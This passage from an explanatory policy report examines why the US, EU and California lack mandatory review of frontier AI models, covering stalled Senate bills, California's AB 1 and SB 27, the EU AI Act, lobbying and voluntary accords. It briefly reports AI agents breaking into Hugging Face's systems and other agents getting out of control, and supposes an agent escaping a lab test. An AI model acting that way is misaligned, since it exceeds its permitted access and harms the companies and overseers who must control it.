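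The senators disagreed about how far to go and who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only after the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cantwell then published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

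Other members of Congress wanted much less regulation or much more. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A review committee would have no decisions to make about the systems the ban covers.

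California's legislature returned to the subject on 7 December, the first day of its new session. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes two bills that go well beyond SB 53. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would make developers assess and address severe threats before they use a model internally or release it. The state would assign evaluators to large developers, so a company could not pick a lenient one. California's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

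SB 27 concerns the pace of development. Developers would report each month how they divide computing power among research, customers and risk reduction. The same office could limit the computing power a developer uses for frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The bill would therefore cover decisions that most company committees never see.

| Measure | Could the government stop a model? | Latest known status |
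|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not under the order, though officials have used other powers | In force; framework unpublished in mid-October |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | It would get 45 days' access before release | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled in late September; no text published by mid-September |
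| Obernolte–Trahan draft | It relies mainly on audits and voluntary standards | Not formally introduced by early December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | It would ban superintelligence outright | Introduced on 23 September; not passed |
| California's AB 1 | Yes, by emergency order | Introduced on 7 December |
| California's SB 27 | It could delay internal use and limit computing power | Introduced on 7 December |

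The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed by then lapses. The House draft could undo some of the California proposals if the next Congress adopted it as written.

### The EU's choice of product law

The EU went further than Congress but took a different approach, modelling its AI Act on its product safety laws. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

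EU law requires an outside body's approval for some AI systems. The maker of a diagnostic program that counts as a medical device, for example, may have to get a certificate from an independent assessor before selling it. For most other high-risk uses, the company checks its own system. The developer of a general-purpose model needs no certificate, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its training passing a threshold of computing power, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a large training run early, but the developer doesn't have to wait for permission.

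Article 2 of the Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market too, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid slowing innovation. But a research ethics board does its main work before research begins, which is the stage that the EU exempted. If an AI agent escaped during a laboratory test, it would be unclear whether the exemption applied, because the developer could call the test exempt research even if the harm happened in somebody else's computers.

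The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after release. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, until December 2027 in many cases.

### No grants to attach conditions to

In 1966, the Public Health Service could require review without asking Congress for power over private business because it made review a condition of its grants, which institutions could turn down. Governments can't use grant conditions this way with frontier developers, who pay for their own training runs.

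AI companies' lack of grants explains why the boards' rules did not automatically extend to them, but not why lawmakers haven't required review in some other way. The FDA reviews drugs that companies develop entirely at their own expense, and SB 53 applies to developers that receive no funding from California. The export controls of June 2026 worked within days on a company that was not seeking a grant.

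According to 高, the Trump administration considered in a December 2025 order using federal grants to press states to give up their AI laws.

### No founding scandal

Congress passed the National Research Act two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study. Similarly, in 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. AI may have no comparable law because it has not had a disaster like these.

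Governments don't always need a scandal to require review. The biosafety committees for genetic engineering began with scientists' worries about experiments that had not yet hurt anybody, but they were a condition of NIH grants. In these few cases, the government could impose review without a disaster if it was funding the research, and otherwise acted after one. AI developers pay for their own research and have not yet caused a disaster on that scale. Together, these two facts explain the lack of required committees better than either does alone.

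In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and other cases of agents getting out of control soon became public. The first industry-wide federal response to these incidents was the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. So a serious, well-publicized accident was not enough to produce a mandate, at least within a few months.

However, the Tuskegee study involved deaths, deception and victims whom reporters could name, while the Hugging Face break-in mostly harmed a company. Congress also took two years to act after Tuskegee, whereas California's lawmakers introduced their bills less than five months after the break-in. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, linked the growing support for slowing frontier development to the break-in. The incident may yet lead to a mandate, though in a state rather than in Washington.

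### Rivalry with China

Trump gave this explanation himself after the White House cancelled the May signing, saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", as quoted by binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. The argument is reasonable up to a point. If an American developer waits three months for approval and a Chinese one does not, the wait shrinks the United States' lead and may not make the world any safer.

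China requires ethics review of some AI projects while competing with other countries to develop AI, so it is hard to argue that rivalry rules out any mandate. However, China's committees have no public record of refusing a project, so the rules may place little burden on Chinese developers. This supports the narrower claim that rivalry discourages a mandate strict enough to delay important models.

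Even this narrower claim has an exception, because in June 2026 the US government delayed leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI out of fear of what they could do in the wrong hands. Rivalry can therefore also be a reason for review, since a foreign government might steal or misuse a model that can hack. Warner argued in September that the US could strengthen AI safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

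The EU is also hard to explain this way. It has few frontier developers and no lead over China to protect, but it didn't require prior approval either. European governments do worry about falling further behind, so competition probably had some influence there too.

### Lobbying, donations and public opinion

Lack of public concern is a poor explanation. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. According to CSIS's analysis, Americans overwhelmingly want the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slows innovation. These findings don't prove that Americans want review committees in particular, and people can hold a strong opinion about AI without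 basing their vote on it.

People suspect lobbying because the law differs from public opinion, and there is good evidence that companies have influenced the details. Technology executives opposed the May order, and the version Trump signed gave the government a third of the time the draft had allowed. Three of the companies the framework would cover helped edit it. ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the bipartisan House effort but wanted changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets.

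Opponents of strict AI rules are also well funded. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

The companies also want different laws. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, and opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong. OpenAI wants one national standard. Google prefers a federally supervised, industry-backed body that would check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on open-weight models. In December Microsoft called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote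 that industry standards "aren't enough on their own".

Lobbying alone probably does not decide the outcome. Many companies want a federal override of state laws, but opposition among Republicans defeated that idea in 2025, according to Semafor. Lobbying better explains why proposals become weaker and slower than why there is no federal law, since several of the largest developers say they want one. A sceptic could answer that a company risks nothing by asking for a law while Congress is deadlocked. A better test will be whether the companies support a particular bill, such as AB 1, once it could delay one of their own models.

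### Scarce expertise

Governments may also lack people who can judge a frontier model. According to 高, no single office is in charge of the secret framework, and three senior officials share the lead. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, told 高 that regulators still need a clear way to classify models. CSIS's analysis criticizes Order 14409 for limiting the departments with the most technical knowledge to a consulting role in parts of the work, and for involving the White House chief of staff in designating the models it covers.

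The shortage of government experts is a strong reason to doubt that an agency could start licensing models next month, but a weaker reason for having no required review. In 1966 the Public Health Service also had too few experts to examine every study, so it made each institution set up a committee. China's rules take a similar approach to AI and add review by outside experts for listed projects. A law requiring a committee at each developer would need far fewer government specialists than licensing would, although a committee of employees would not be very independent.

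The US government also has more expertise than it did. Five large developers had already agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models for national security risks before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Order 14409 rules out licensing but creates a government test of whether a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need. If that test works, the shortage of expertise will become a less convincing excuse, at least where the risk is hacking. The test would not help much with the risk that people lose control of a model.

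### Voluntary promises instead of law

A government that is unsure about a mandate can accept promises from companies and claim some progress, as with the accord of September 2026. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

The accord did not cause the Senate deadlock. Disagreements had resurfaced by 11 September, and Everett and Gold reported the standstill early on 29 September, before the companies signed. The senators may have known an agreement was coming, but they were disputing the content of the bill.

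There is better evidence that the June order hindered negotiations in Congress. Semafor called an unexpected order from Trump "another wrench in the works", and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a few days to "put everything together again". A voluntary scheme can delay a law simply because legislators have to work out what is left for the law to do.

Promises can also lead to laws. Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 made the practice compulsory in California. Lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do, because the companies can hardly call it impossible. But this route has limits, as no developer had offered to accept an outside veto and SB 53 did not create one.

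### The case against a mandate

Cruz objected that Warner's bill would concentrate authority, which is probably the best argument against required review of AI. A hospital's board can block one trial at one hospital, but a federal board that controlled access to the most capable models would have power over much of the economy and over a tool that people increasingly use to get information.

Cruz has long been suspicious of official oversight. In an earlier hearing, the senator described even government guidance on AI as "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP, and argued that heavy compliance costs would fall on startups. People who disagree with Cruz on most issues have a similar fear. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. A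 president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders might never find out if the framework were secret.

Secrecy can also favour big companies, because a small developer can't prepare for a test whose rules only its larger rivals have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its framework.

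These are good arguments against unchecked power over AI models, but weaker ones against a law that limits that power. The government blocked models in 2026 without a mandate, so the lack of a law didn't prevent the concentration of authority that Cruz fears. Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse the decision. Cruz's own negotiations had produced a draft with a right to challenge the government in court. The senator who blocked Warner's bill and the critics of Trump's secret framework therefore have fairly similar views on court review.
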